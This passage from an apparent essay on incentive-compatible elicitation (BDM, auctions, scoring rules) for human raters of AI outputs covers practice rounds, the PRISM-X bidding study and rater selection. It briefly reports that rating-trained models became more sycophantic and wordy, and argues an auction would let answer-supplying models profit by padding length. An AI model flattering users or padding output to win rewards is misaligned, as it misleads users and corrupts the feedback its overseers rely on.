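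Showing each row on a separate screen led to more "multiple switching", where someone might prefer an item to $1.50, then $1.80 to the item, then the item to $2.20. Brown and Healy argue that these reversals must reflect people's preferences, because the separated format gives no reason to misreport. That explanation doesn't work for a $2 card, because every row has a right answer and a reversal can only be a slip. A company can therefore count reversals to get a rough measure of how carelessly a rater is answering, which it couldn't do if she stated only a single asking price. Twenty separate screens are feasible in a practice round, but hardly for every output she rates afterwards.

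No redesign has yet removed the need for testing. Brown, Liu and Tsoi tried three formats that ought to be easier to understand in *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?* They were a price that falls until the seller stops it, a format with added help in working out the payoffs, and a price list that descends step by step. The descending list seemed to reduce misconceptions, but none of the three made asking prices more accurate overall.

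### A practice round for raters

Suppose a company will ask raters to price the work of checking an answer, with fees drawn between $0 and $5. It first gives each rater two cards, worth $1 and $4. She names an ask for each, the company draws a price between $0 and $5, and it pays her for one card chosen at random. The range and wording should be the same as in the real task, since both can affect asks. Two cards are better than one because most mistakes raise the ask for the $1 card, whatever their cause, while the ask for the $4 card shows which kind of mistake the rater made.

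The rater also answers some questions about the rules. One question is what she receives if she asks for $2 and the company draws $3.10. The answer is $3.10, and a rater who says $2 has the first-price misconception. Another is whether she does the job if the draw is $1.40, and the answer is no. The most important is whether asking for $3 when she would accept $2 could ever get her a higher fee for the same job. It could not, but she could get the arithmetic right and still think a high ask is shrewd. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024), an experiment on a matching procedure in which ranking honestly is a dominant strategy, makes the same distinction. It scores participants separately on whether they understand how the procedure works, whether they understand that honesty is best, and whether they rank honestly.

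A comprehension test should count raters' first attempts. In their 2026 plan, Horlick and colleagues require participants to answer 11 comprehension questions correctly, but they note that participants may do so by trial and error, so they also record wrong attempts.

The company should fix the pass mark before anyone takes the test. Otherwise it can try several and keep the one that gives the results it likes. One reasonable rule would be to pass a rater whose two asks are each within 25 cents of the card's value and who answers the question about the $3 ask correctly the first time. Someone who picks amounts at random has a 10% chance of landing that close on one card and a 1% chance on both.

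A strict rule may fail most raters on the first try, so the company needs to plan for teaching and a second test with cards of different values. It is unclear which teaching method works best. *Identifying the Most Efficient Training Method for the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) Mechanism* (Park, 2025) is a registered comparison of three: quizzes with immediate feedback, a minute of reflection before revising a bid, and a price distribution that makes mistakes easier to notice. The registry entry gives no results. Quizzes are the natural choice for now, since the company needs the questions anyway.

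Even effective screening can leave an unrepresentative group of raters, since Drichoutis and Nayga's results suggest that people with weaker reasoning scores fail more often. This hardly matters if the task is checking sums, but it does if the raters are supposed to represent the public. Passing also shows only that a rater can state a value printed on a card, whereas in the real task she must first work out what her time is worth to her. Which prices were likely to be drawn still influenced the bids of people whom Tymula and colleagues had screened for comprehension.

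### Telling first-price shading from noise

The two cards give different results for different mistakes:

| How the rater chooses | Ask for the $1 card | Ask for the $4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the offer | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Thinks she will receive her own ask | $3.00 | $4.50 |
| Drifts halfway to the middle of the range | $1.75 | $3.25 |
| Picks at random | anything, $2.50 on average | anything, $2.50 on average |

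Suppose 200 raters take the test, and 90 ask for amounts within 25 cents of the right value on both cards. Of the other 110, 30 ask for close to the first-price figures, about $3 for the cheap card and about $4.50 for the other, and the rest are scattered. A cluster near $3 on the cheap card alone would prove little, because about 11 of the 110 would land within 25 cents of it if they all picked at random, and a liking for round numbers could easily add more. But only about one in a hundred random pickers would come that close to both figures, so chance would produce about one such rater, far fewer than 30.

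Not every rater with the misconception will give exactly those figures. A cautious one would ask for less than $3 to improve her chances of a sale. But she still wouldn't ask for less than $4 on the more valuable card, because she would expect to lose money by selling. A rater who picks at random asks for less than $4 on that card four times in five, and one who drifts towards the middle always does. The question about the $3.10 draw is a second check.

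The company should care which mistake a rater is making, because the two affect its data differently. A rater who shades consistently keeps her own items in the right order but halves the distance between them, so her asks for the two cards differ by $1.50 instead of $3. The company can rank jobs wrongly when it compares her asks with other people's. Suppose she would do one job for $1 but asks $3, while a colleague who needs $2.50 for another job truthfully asks $2.50. The company will wrongly conclude that the first job is the more costly one, and collecting more asks from the same two raters would not correct the error. Random asks carry no information about value, and averaging them only brings the result closer to the middle of the range.

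Explaining again to a shader that she receives the drawn fee, never her own ask, and then testing her with new cards is safer than correcting her asks by formula. Doubling her $3 ask and subtracting the $5 maximum gives her true $1 only if she chooses optimally under the rule she has imagined, and the results of Bull and colleagues give little reason to expect that. A rater whose asks are scattered may need a shorter explanation and a few worked examples. If her asks are still scattered on the second test, the company should pay her a fixed fee and leave her asks out of its estimates.

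## Deciding what the rater puts a price on

A rater who passes the practice round can state what a thing is worth to her, but her price helps the company only if that worth depends on something the company wants to know. For example, the company may want to know whether the citations in a legal memo are real. It can't learn this from her honest bid for a month's access to a chatbot, which shows how much she would get out of the chatbot, or from her honest ask for checking the memo, which shows the least pay she would accept.

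### Selling the output or the model

A rater's bid for the output itself is a poor measure of its quality. Suppose the company shows her an answer, asks for the most she would pay for it and then draws a price. She has already read the answer, so if it explained opportunity cost well, she now understands opportunity cost and would gain nothing more by buying the text. Her honest bid is close to zero whether the answer is brilliant or useless. If she bids before reading, she can't know how good the answer is. As a compromise, she could skim a long report before bidding for the file, but an error on a page she skipped won't affect her bid.

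*Artificial Aesthetics* describes the bids in one place as offers for premium access to a model and in another as offers for the use of a chosen text, so it is unclear which of the two was for sale. The texts were an explanation of opportunity cost, a draft email to a manager and advice on choosing between two trips. Participants could have copied these from the screen, so anyone who thought she was buying a text had reason to bid nothing, and 12.8% of the 117 participants did bid zero. The average bid was $6.70, so most participants presumably had future use in mind or bid more freely because the $15 they were spending was imaginary.

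Access to a model is easier to sell, because the buyer will ask it new questions. But her bid depends on how often she would use the model, what she can afford and what else is available. If a free chatbot does nearly as well, an honest bid is only what the improvement over it is worth to her.

### Bids for four models

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) collected such bids on a larger scale in *PRISM-X*. Their 530 participants, from 52 countries, had supplied ratings for PRISM two years earlier. Each participant held conversations on four themes: anything she liked, her values, a controversial subject and her emotional wellbeing. Each time, she talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was the base model, a small version of Meta's Llama. The second had extra training on everybody's PRISM ratings, and the third had the same training plus an adjustment to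 the individual user. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the user in its instructions. After each conversation, participants ranked the models, scored each from 0 to 100 and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each.

| Compared with the base model | Weekly bid | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted to the user | +$0.43 | +5.8 |
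| Trained on ratings | +$0.33 | +4.3 |
| Given a description of the user | −$0.22 | −3.6 |

The models ranked in the same order by bid as by score, and within a conversation the two measures gave the same favourite 72.3% of the time. People's scores and their own explicit rankings gave the same favourite in 68.8% of conversations, so the bids matched the scores about as well as two unpaid judgements matched each other.

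The bids were in money, so a company setting a subscription price learns more from "43 cents a week" than from "5.8 points". But the bids added little for deciding which model people liked better. The two trained models' scores differed by a small but statistically significant margin. Their bids differed by 10 cents, which fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

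Bids also depended heavily on who was bidding. Lasting differences between people accounted for 62% of the variation in bids that the model, the theme and technical faults didn't explain, compared with 23% for scores. Assuming bids are normally distributed, these figures imply that if one person bids for the best-liked model and another bids for the base model, the best-liked model gets the higher bid only about 55% of the time. A company should therefore compare each rater's bids with one another and be wary of comparing them with other people's.

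This may be why *Artificial Aesthetics* found no significant link between bids and rated quality. Each participant made a single bid, for the model they had chosen, so the analysis could only compare bids between people. Each additional point on a seven-point style index was associated with a bid 52 cents higher (standard error 65 cents). The paper concludes that people notice good style in AI text but won't pay for it. But the estimate is compatible with anything from a discount of about 75 cents to a premium of about $1.80, so the study could easily have missed a premium as large as those in *PRISM-X*.

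In *PRISM-X*, understanding the rules affected how much people bid but not how they compared the models. Before bidding, participants worked through two examples. In one, Alice bids $3 for a subscription to a model, the price turns out to be $4, and participants had to say whether she gets it and what she pays. They saw the right answers immediately and didn't have to try again after a mistake. Each correct answer about what the bidder pays was associated with bids 50 cents lower, while the premiums and the discount stayed the same to the cent.

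### Bids that nobody carries out

Nobody in either experiment received what she had bid for. The effect on incentives follows from the cost formula for a wrong bid. If the bidder thinks that the sale will go ahead with probability q, the expected cost of bidding b when her value is v becomes

q × (b − v)²/(2R).

*PRISM-X* promised participants that the researchers would pick one of the four assistants at random and sell access to anyone whose bid was high enough. Suppose a participant fully believed this and thought every price up to $10 was equally likely. Bidding $1 more than access to an assistant was worth to her would then cost her an average of 5 cents if that assistant was picked, or 1.25 cents after accounting for the one-in-four chance of its being picked. If she thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the researchers would keep their promise, the expected cost would fall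 to about an eighth of a cent. If she thought there was no chance, every bid would serve her equally well.

The rater's incentive depends on what she believes when she bids. Kirk and colleagues call their bids hypothetical, but participants learned only in the debriefing that no subscriptions were available, so those who had believed the promise had the usual reason to bid honestly. An employer can't rely on this, because raters who come back the following week will know that the last promise was empty. The price was also the researchers' cost of providing the service, whereas a standard BDM draws the price at random. A participant who felt sure that this cost was under $2 a week could bid $3 or $9 with the same result, just as Vieweg could after he heard Goethe's price.

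Bids may still be accurate even if they are never carried out. Drichoutis and colleagues found that people's asking prices for a card of known value were no less accurate when payment was hypothetical than when it was real. Many people probably tell the truth because it is easier than making something up. But a company that collects hypothetical bids relies on the rater's goodwill, just as it would if it asked for a score out of ten, which is easier to explain.

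### What an output is worth and whether it is correct

Suppose the company does carry out the sales, and sells outputs that raters can't simply remember. In the running example, a rater who sees "fine" believes that the output is correct with probability 0.9, and one who sees "flawed" believes it with probability 0.4. One rater would get $10 of use from a correct output and $2 from an incorrect one, because even a bad draft saves her some typing. Another would get $4 and $1. If both simply weigh the amounts by their probabilities, their honest bids are:

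| | Output seems "fine" | Output seems "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with values of $10 and $2 | $9.20 | $5.20 |
| Rater with values of $4 and $1 | $3.70 | $2.20 |

All four bids are truthful, yet the first rater bids more for an output she thinks is probably wrong than the second bids for one she thinks is probably right. Comparing each rater's bids only with her own other bids would help if her values stayed the same from one output to the next, but a recipe may be worth $3 to her tonight and an accurate tax memo nothing. To recover her probability of 0.9 or 0.4 from a bid, the company has to know what a correct and an incorrect output are worth to her. It could set those amounts itself by selling her a bet that pays a fixed sum if the output is correct, as long as someone will find out whether it is.

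In these examples, a correct output is at least worth more to the rater than an incorrect one, but that need not be so. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score replies on a ten-point scale for sycophancy, defined as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Each extra point went with a user rating 2.25 points higher, after allowing for length and three other traits. Each extra 100 characters in a model's opening reply also multiplied the odds that the user preferred it by 1.57. The models trained on ratings were wordier and more sycophantic than those that weren't.

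These are correlations, and people rewarded specific, tailored content more than flattery. One more point of such content was associated with 4.88 more rating points. The correlations also concern ratings, not bids, but the two usually favoured the same model, so the bids probably reflect the same tastes. BDM can't remove those tastes, because a rater who enjoys being agreed with and bids accordingly has reported her value correctly. The experiment also can't show how much a factual mistake would lower bids, since conversations about values and feelings have few right answers.

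### Prices compared with plain ratings

If the company only wants to know which outputs people prefer, it may do better without prices. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, had people value snack foods on a scale from 0 to 4 and then choose between pairs of the same snacks. One group gave ratings with no incentive. Another gave BDM prices in dollars, on a scale that looked identical. A third gave ratings knowing that the experimenter might draw two snacks at random and give them the one they had rated higher. The researchers then counted how often people chose the snack they had valued more highly.

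| How people valued the snacks | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid ratings | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Ratings with an incentive | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| BDM prices | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The deficit is clear in the laboratory, but online it is small and barely significant, and only on a one-sided test. Poor instructions are unlikely to be the explanation, since the laboratory version used the list of choices that Healy recommends. People didn't rush the prices either, as they spent nearly half a second longer on each one than on an unpaid rating.

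Hascher and colleagues suspect that the prices were too close together. The groups that gave ratings spread them over the whole scale, while the group that gave prices mostly used only part of it, with an average price of $1.09 in the laboratory. When two snacks are priced a few cents apart, a small change in either price can reverse their order. Excluding pairs that people had valued within half a point of each other cut the laboratory gap between unpaid ratings and prices from 6.6 percentage points to 2.5. AI answers to the same question are often close in quality, so their prices may well be too close together too.

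The rating with an incentive is worth a company's attention because it makes honesty the rater's best strategy without anyone having to explain drawn prices to her. A rater could score several models and receive a month's access to whichever of two randomly chosen ones she had scored higher. She would have no reason to misstate the order, but she would also have no incentive to report the size of the gaps accurately, since she gets the same model whether she scores the pair 4 and 0 or 3 and 2.

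Payment may still matter for other kinds of rating. These participants had to report how much they liked crisps, which people know without investigating. A rater who has to open six cited sources before she has anything to report may be tempted to skip them, and Hascher and colleagues did not test that temptation.

### Pricing the rater's work

The company could instead have the rater price her labour, by naming her asking price before she sees the output. The company can actually carry out this trade, and the labour is undoubtedly hers to sell. Her asking price covers her time, her boredom and whatever else she could be doing.

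BDM gives the rater no new reason to report honestly on the output. If she asks for $2 and the draw is $3.10, she earns $3.10 whether she writes "fine" or "flawed", and unless somebody checks, she earns it even if she hasn't read the output. Once she has the job, she has the same incentives as any worker on a fixed fee.

A company could still use asks of this kind to learn what it has to pay. Economists have studied how little online workers will accept, mostly by watching which offers they take. A reservation wage is a worker's reservation price for an hour of work. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, estimated it on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online tasks, by lowering pay until each worker quit. The task was clicking back and forth between two bars, and each block of ten clicks paid a little less than the one before. In one version,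 total earnings approached a limit of 10 cents and reached 5 cents after ten blocks. The tenth block paid 0.36 cents, and the eleventh would have paid 0.34. A worker who needed ten seconds a block and stopped after the tenth had accepted about $1.29 an hour and refused about $1.21, so her reservation wage lay between the two. Pooling such estimates gave a median of $1.38 an hour.

*The Online Laboratory* (2010) reports another experiment on the same platform, which offered workers varying sums to do more of a paragraph task and found a median reservation wage of 14 cents an hour. Both figures come from simple tasks in 2010, and neither is a guide to what an expert would now ask for checking a legal memo. But the tenfold gap between them suggests that a reservation wage measured on one task and by one method may not carry over to a different task or method.

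Even on a single task, the price a rater asks may be less stable than BDM requires. Horton and Chilton found that workers responded to pay but hardly at all to how long each block took. Some were working toward an earnings target, and many liked to finish on a total divisible by five cents. A worker who has earned 24 cents and wants 25 will do the next job for less than she would have asked a minute earlier. If raters behave like this, their asks will depend partly on how much they have already earned, and a higher ask won't reliably mean that an output takes longer to check.

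Raters may also misjudge their own costs. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) reports that 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks earned a median of about $2 an hour, although the average requester paid more than $11. The median was lower partly because low-paying requesters posted much more of the work, and partly because of unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks or doing work that a requester then rejected. A rater who forgets this unpaid time when she names her price will ask for too little, even if she understands BDM.

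### Who gets the work

A larger problem is that the cheapest raters may be the ones who do the least work. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful raters apply to check one long output each. The careless raters plan to write "fine" without looking, which costs them $2 in time and effort. The careful raters plan to check the output properly, which costs them $12. All of them state their costs truthfully, and the company draws a separate fee between $0 and $20 for each rater.

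A careless rater gets the job whenever her fee is at least $2, which happens 90% of the time. A careful rater needs at least $12, which happens 40% of the time. The company therefore hires about 90 careless raters and 40 careful ones, so careful raters are half of the applicants but only 31% of those hired. If careful raters spot 60% of flawed outputs, like the rater in the running example, the whole group will spot about 18%, compared with 30% for a group with equal numbers of each.

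The company also pays more per job than it would with a fixed fee. Careless raters receive $11 on average and careful ones $16, which comes to about $12.50 a job. A fixed fee just above $12 would have attracted all 200 applicants, half of them careful. No fixed fee could have attracted a higher proportion of careful raters, because any fee high enough for a careful rater is also high enough for a careless one.

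The company could set that fixed fee only if it knew the $12, and BDM may help it find that figure. It could collect asks from a small group and use them to set a fixed fee for different people, so that nobody's ask affects her own future pay.

### Whether careful raters ask for more

The example assumes that better raters need higher pay, and the evidence for this is mixed. The study closest to rating work, Hassairi's *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages* (2016), supports the assumption. Hassairi analysed an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers marked images as suitable or unsuitable for sensitive audiences. The researchers had sorted the images beforehand, so they could check every label, and they varied each worker's pay over six days. Workers with higher reservation wages did better work, and this relationship was about twice as strong as the effect of pay. However, Hassairi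 measured reservation wages crudely, as the lowest pay each worker had accepted, so a worker who never received a low offer will seem more demanding than she is.

Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, found a much milder pattern among online data-entry workers, who chose between a randomly set hourly wage and payment by the piece. A 10% rise in the hourly offer attracted workers whose productivity was higher by 1.6% of the average. This is because fast workers earn more by the piece, so they need a higher hourly wage to switch.

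An experiment that used BDM found the opposite for some workers. For *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack (2017) hired day labourers in rural Malawi to sort beans. Each worker named the lowest piece rate she would accept, and a random draw then set the rate. The researchers could measure how pay affected effort by comparing workers who named the same minimum but drew different rates, and how ability varied with the minimum by comparing workers who drew the same rate. Higher rates raised output. But according to *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, a summary of the experiment, they did not attract more productive workers, and the men they attracted were less productive on average. Hassairi credits the Malawi researchers with one possible explanation, that men with good alternatives had skills that were no use for sorting.

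Whether raters who ask for more are more or less accurate thus seems to depend on why their time is expensive. A rater may ask for a lot because she reads every footnote, or because she has a well-paid job in an unrelated trade. A company that knows whether some of its outputs are correct could test the relationship by copying the Malawi design and comparing the accuracy of raters who asked for different amounts but received the same fee.

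### Auctions for ratings

The company could instead use a second-price auction, in which the lowest ask wins and the winner receives the second-lowest ask. Raters would compete, the company wouldn't have to draw random fees, and honesty would be a dominant strategy for the same reason as in BDM. But with one careless and one careful rater, the careless one asks for less and wins every time, whereas BDM gives the careful rater the job 40% of the time.

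*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) works out how a buyer should run an auction when it can't observe quality and the sellers with the lowest costs may do the worst work. Under fairly general conditions, the best auction forbids bids in certain ranges. Sellers who would have bid in a forbidden range bid the next permitted amount instead, and a lottery settles ties. If the company forbids asks below $12, the careless and the careful rater both ask for $12, and the careful one wins half the time. The floor stops the auction from favouring the careless rater, but the asks no longer reveal what the work costs each rater. The company also still can't tell which rater is careful, so it gets no better a mix of raters than the one that applied.

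*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) proposes an auction for the data used in RLHF. The bidders are language models that supply answers, so the proposal doesn't deal with human raters. Four models answer the same instruction, and each reports the quality of its answer, which the paper equates with length. The mechanism keeps the two longest answers and pays both suppliers according to the length of the second-longest.

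Zhang and Duan's experiment tested only which answers to train on. They took an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each instruction, and trained a model on the best and second-best answers. When the budget was small, this worked better than the usual method of pairing the best answer with a random other one. When they used all the data and gave more weight to pairs whose scores were further apart, the two methods did about equally well. The experiment assumed that suppliers would report the scores truthfully, so it can't show that the auction makes anyone honest.

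There is reason to doubt that it would. The paper relies on the theory of second-price auctions, in which the winner's bid never sets her own price. Here the runner-up is also a winner, and its own token count sets the payment. Suppose the four answers run to 400, 300, 250 and 200 tokens, the word fragments used to measure text for language models. Both winners are paid for 300 tokens, but if the runner-up pads its answer to 390, both are paid for 390. Padding is therefore profitable whenever a token earns more than it costs to produce. Length is a bad quality to subsidise, given how much users in *PRISM-X* already rewarded it.

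*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) offers a sounder design for a buyer who wants data to estimate some quantity. Each seller has a number V, which is smaller when her data are more informative. The error from n data points is about V/n. A seller's score is her price times her V, and the lowest score wins. Suppose one seller charges $1 a label and has a V of 4, while another charges $3 and has a V of 1. Their scores are 4 and 3, so the second seller wins. The buyer pays her the price at which her score would equal her rival's, here $4 a label. If the buyer knows every V, stating her true cost is a dominant strategy for each seller.

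If only the sellers know their V, the cheaper one can claim a V of 2. Her score falls to 2, she wins, and she receives $1.50 for labels that cost her $1. Hu and colleagues therefore add a statistical test of the data she delivers, and the buyer cancels the contract if the data look much worse than she claimed. Under certain conditions, nearly truthful claims then become nearly optimal as the buyer purchases more data. For ratings, the scheme's success depends on what the test measures. If it measures only scatter, a rater who writes "fine" on every output will pass as perfectly precise, because her labels have no scatter. To catch her, the company needs some outputs it already knows are flawed.

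## Having raters bet on correctness when the answer will be revealed

A company can sometimes find out whether an output was right soon enough to settle a bet on it. For example, it can run a program against tests overnight, or wait until Friday for the sales figure that the AI predicted. In these cases, it can offer the rater a bet that pays a fixed sum if the output is correct, and use the price she puts on the bet to work out how likely she thinks that is.

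A price in dollars would also reflect the rater's attitude to risk. Suppose the bet pays $20 and she thinks it has a 40% chance of winning. She might sell it for $8, its average payout, or for $6 if she dislikes risk. The company couldn't tell whether a $6 price meant that she disliked risk or that she thought the bet was less likely to win. The probability BDM avoids this by having her state her price as a chance of winning the same $20.

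### How the bet works

Healy presents the procedure as a list like the one for the cheeseburger, with 100 rows. On each row, the rater can have either $20 if the output is correct or a fixed chance of $20, which is 1% on the first row, 2% on the second, and so on up to 100%. She names the row at which she would switch from the first option to the second, and a random draw decides which row counts. If she thinks the output is 40% likely to be correct, she should switch at about row 40, where the two options are equally good.

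Healy credits Grether with first using such a list to elicit beliefs, in 1981, and Karni with a formal analysis of the method in 2009. Karni was one of the two economists who objected to pricing lotteries with BDM. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* traces the method back to Smith in 1961 and notes that it has no settled name.

To see why honesty pays, let q be the rater's belief that the output is correct and x the number she reports. The company draws a number y between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If y is no higher than x, she keeps the bet and wins with probability q. If y is higher, she swaps the bet for a lottery that wins with probability y. Her overall chance of winning is

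W(x) = xq + ∫ₓ¹ y dy = xq + (1 − x²)/2.

The slope of this expression is q − x, so raising the report x increases the chance of winning when x is below q and decreases it when x is above q. The best report is therefore x = q. A rater who reports honestly wins with probability (1 + q²)/2, and reporting any other x lowers that probability by (x − q)²/2.

The rater who has spotted a flaw believes that the output is correct with probability 0.4. If she reports 0.4, she wins with probability 0.58, which is worth $11.60 on average. If she reports 0.6, her chance falls to 0.56, worth $11.20, so the false report costs her 40 cents. The two reports lead to different results only when the draw falls between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens one time in five. In those cases, the false report leaves her with a 40% chance of winning instead of a lottery that averages 50%.

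The 40-cent penalty is larger than most in this subject, but the bet is expensive. In the running example, an honest rater wins an average of $16.80 per output, and even a rater who always reports zero wins half the time. A company would probably pay out on one randomly chosen output in a hundred, which would lower the average cost to about 17 cents per output and the penalty to less than half a cent.

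### What the rater has to be like

Both options pay either $20 or nothing, so a rater who dislikes risk has no reason to misstate her report. Karni and Safra's objection doesn't apply either, because it requires several possible prizes. When there is only one prize, even their bidder wants the highest overall chance of winning it, and W(x) is highest when the report is truthful.

Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, lists three remaining assumptions, including that the rater prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one and that she treats a bet on the output like a lottery with the same odds. Some people dislike odds they have to judge for themselves, and such a rater might give up a bet she thinks she has a 40% chance of winning for a lottery with a known 35% chance. The company can check for this by sometimes offering a bet that pays if the output is flawed. If she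 switches to the lottery at 35% on one bet and 55% on the other, the figures add up to only 90%, and the company should not take either as her belief.

The third assumption is that she has no other stake in the answer. A rater who also earns a bonus for each confirmed flaw already gains if the output is wrong. She might overstate the chance that it is correct to make sure she wins something either way.

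### Scoring rules

The main alternative is a proper scoring rule, which pays according to how close a forecast came to the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the company could pay $20 × [1 − (1 − x)²] if the output is correct and $20 × (1 − x²) if it is flawed. A rater who reports x instead of q then loses $20 × (x − q)² on average. The rater who believes 0.4 and reports 0.6 has an expected loss of 80 cents, twice that under the probability BDM with a $20 prize.

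But this holds only for a rater who cares just about her average earnings. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) explain in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* that a risk-averse person under such a rule reports a number closer to 50% than she believes, because that makes her two possible payments more alike. For example, if a rater's satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, her best report is about 83% for an output she thinks is 90% likely to be correct, and about 42% for one she thinks is 40% likely to be correct. The company would see less difference between the two outputs than she does.

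The distortion should be much smaller if raters spread their forecast over a scale. Harrison and colleagues asked students how many of the 100 balls in a spinning cage were red, and had them divide 100 tokens among ten ranges. Paying in money rather than in chances of a prize changed the average answer by only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. So a company could probably pay raters in money to estimate what share of a report's citations are real. It has more reason to pay in chances of a prize when the question is simply whether an output is correct.

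### How well people report their beliefs

Holt and Smith (2016) tested the list version in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*. A computer picked one of two cups containing different mixes of coloured marbles and drew from it. Participants then judged the chance that a particular cup was in use, much as a rater judges whether an output is correct from what she notices in it. The list produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than either stating a number under BDM rules or using the quadratic rule.

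Burfurd and Wilkening (2018), in *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, found less reason to prefer a list. They compared a detailed description of the rules, a list, and an explanation in which a participant might exchange her bet for a draw from a bag of black and white chips. All three produced similarly accurate reports, but the bag was the quickest to use. A quiz before the task made a much larger difference, with reports off by an average of 11 percentage points when participants took it and 20 when they didn't. Without the quiz, about a quarter of all reports were exactly 0 or 100. A company may therefore gain more from a good quiz than from redesigning the form.

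Another version replaces the stated number with a clock. The lottery's chance of winning rises from zero until the rater takes the lottery or the clock stops at a randomly chosen point. If the clock stops first, she keeps her bet. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) found that this version was more accurate when enough participants were naive about the rules. However, when the clock stops first, the company learns only a lower limit on the rater's confidence. With honest raters in the running example, this would happen for 80 of every 100 outputs, because raters hold out longest on outputs they trust. The company would get an exact figure for only 20 outputs, 12 of them among the 20 that seem flawed.

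### When explaining the incentives backfires

A rule that is truthful in theory can still make reports worse once people see how it works. The best evidence is about an alternative method, the binarized scoring rule, which uses the quadratic score as the chance of winning a prize. Like the probability BDM, it should make risk aversion irrelevant.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a red urn had been selected and asked them to report it back. They also told all the students that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning $8. Students who could see exactly how each possible report would affect their chance of winning gave a wrong number 41.5% of the time. Those who saw no figures were wrong 21.7% of the time. In the first group, 15% answered correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 50% in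 the second.

The wrong answers in the first group leaned towards 50%, and the payoffs may explain this. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports it will win with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. The overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83% because red is four times as likely as blue, but the change can look attractive because it adds 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and takes away only 5 if it is red. In a separate test, the researchers offered people the same pairs of chances without asking for a belief, and most failed to pick the best pair.

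Participants could also learn to misreport. One group saw no figures beforehand but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had given them. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, but didn't test for it in new participants.

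A pull of this kind would make AI outputs look more alike than raters think they are. A rater who moved a quarter of the way towards 0.5 would report 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.4 as 0.425, shrinking the difference between them by a quarter. Danz and colleagues found a comparable effect when they repeated a study of confidence and competition. When nobody saw the payoff figures, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. The gap fell to an insignificant 4 points when participants saw the figures.

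The probability BDM may have a similar problem. Sun gave 99 online participants known probabilities to report, and explained the rule in full to about half of them. Participants who got the explanation but failed at least one of four questions about it gave false reports 23 percentage points more often than those who got no explanation. Those who passed all four gave false reports about as often as the group without an explanation. People who fail such questions might report carelessly even without an explanation, so this comparison probably overstates the harm from confusion. But if carelessness explained the whole gap, those who passed should have done better than the group without an explanation, and they didn't.

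In Sun's data, too, the reports of confused participants moved towards the centre. Misunderstanding seems a likelier cause than a wish to play safe. Under the probability BDM, a rater who wants the same chance of winning whatever the truth should report zero, which gives her a 50% chance.

### Whether to pay for beliefs at all

In some comparisons, unpaid questions have produced answers at least as accurate as paid ones. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule and BDM both took participants more time and effort than an unpaid question and produced somewhat less accurate answers, though BDM reduced accuracy less. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under BDM, as did those who found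 it hard and put in more effort. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) found that unpaid reports about a two-player game were as accurate as paid ones, though paid reports better predicted what people went on to do.

These results are a reason not to assume that a clever payment rule will improve honest people's answers. They provide less evidence about raters who have a reason to be dishonest. Someone reporting the chance that an urn is red saves no work by lying, but a rater might hide a flaw because reporting it may mean writing a paragraph about it.

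Rating is also harder than repeating a known probability. In *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy describes a study with John Kagel in which pairs of people discussed their reports over chat. Those who knew nothing about the payment rule did well on easy questions but worst on hard ones. Healy suggests that the rule's details may distract people from an easy question but help them concentrate on a hard one. Few pairs tried to manipulate their pay under either the list or the binarized rule, and most errors seemed to come from confusion.

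A reasonable compromise for a company is to explain the draw in ordinary words, test raters on it, and leave out the table of payoffs. When Danz and colleagues tried a short verbal description with their binarized rule, 24.5% of reports were false, close to the rate with no description. They are uneasy about hiding incentives from the people those incentives are meant to motivate. A company can at least offer the full details to anyone who asks, as they did. Only one of the 60 students in the group without figures took up the offer.

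The company could also ask for less precision. In one of Healy's examples, a person chooses one of three bets on an event. In the rating task, the first bet would pay $20 if the output is correct, the second $20 if it is flawed, and the third $20 with a 66% chance regardless. A rater who thinks the output is 90% likely to be correct takes the first bet, and one who thinks it is 40% likely takes the third. The first rater would earn $4.80 less on average by choosing the third bet, so even an inattentive rater has good reason to choose the bet that fits her belief. The company learns only whether that belief is high, low or in between, but this may be enough to decide which outputs need a second look.

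### Why somebody has to reveal the answer

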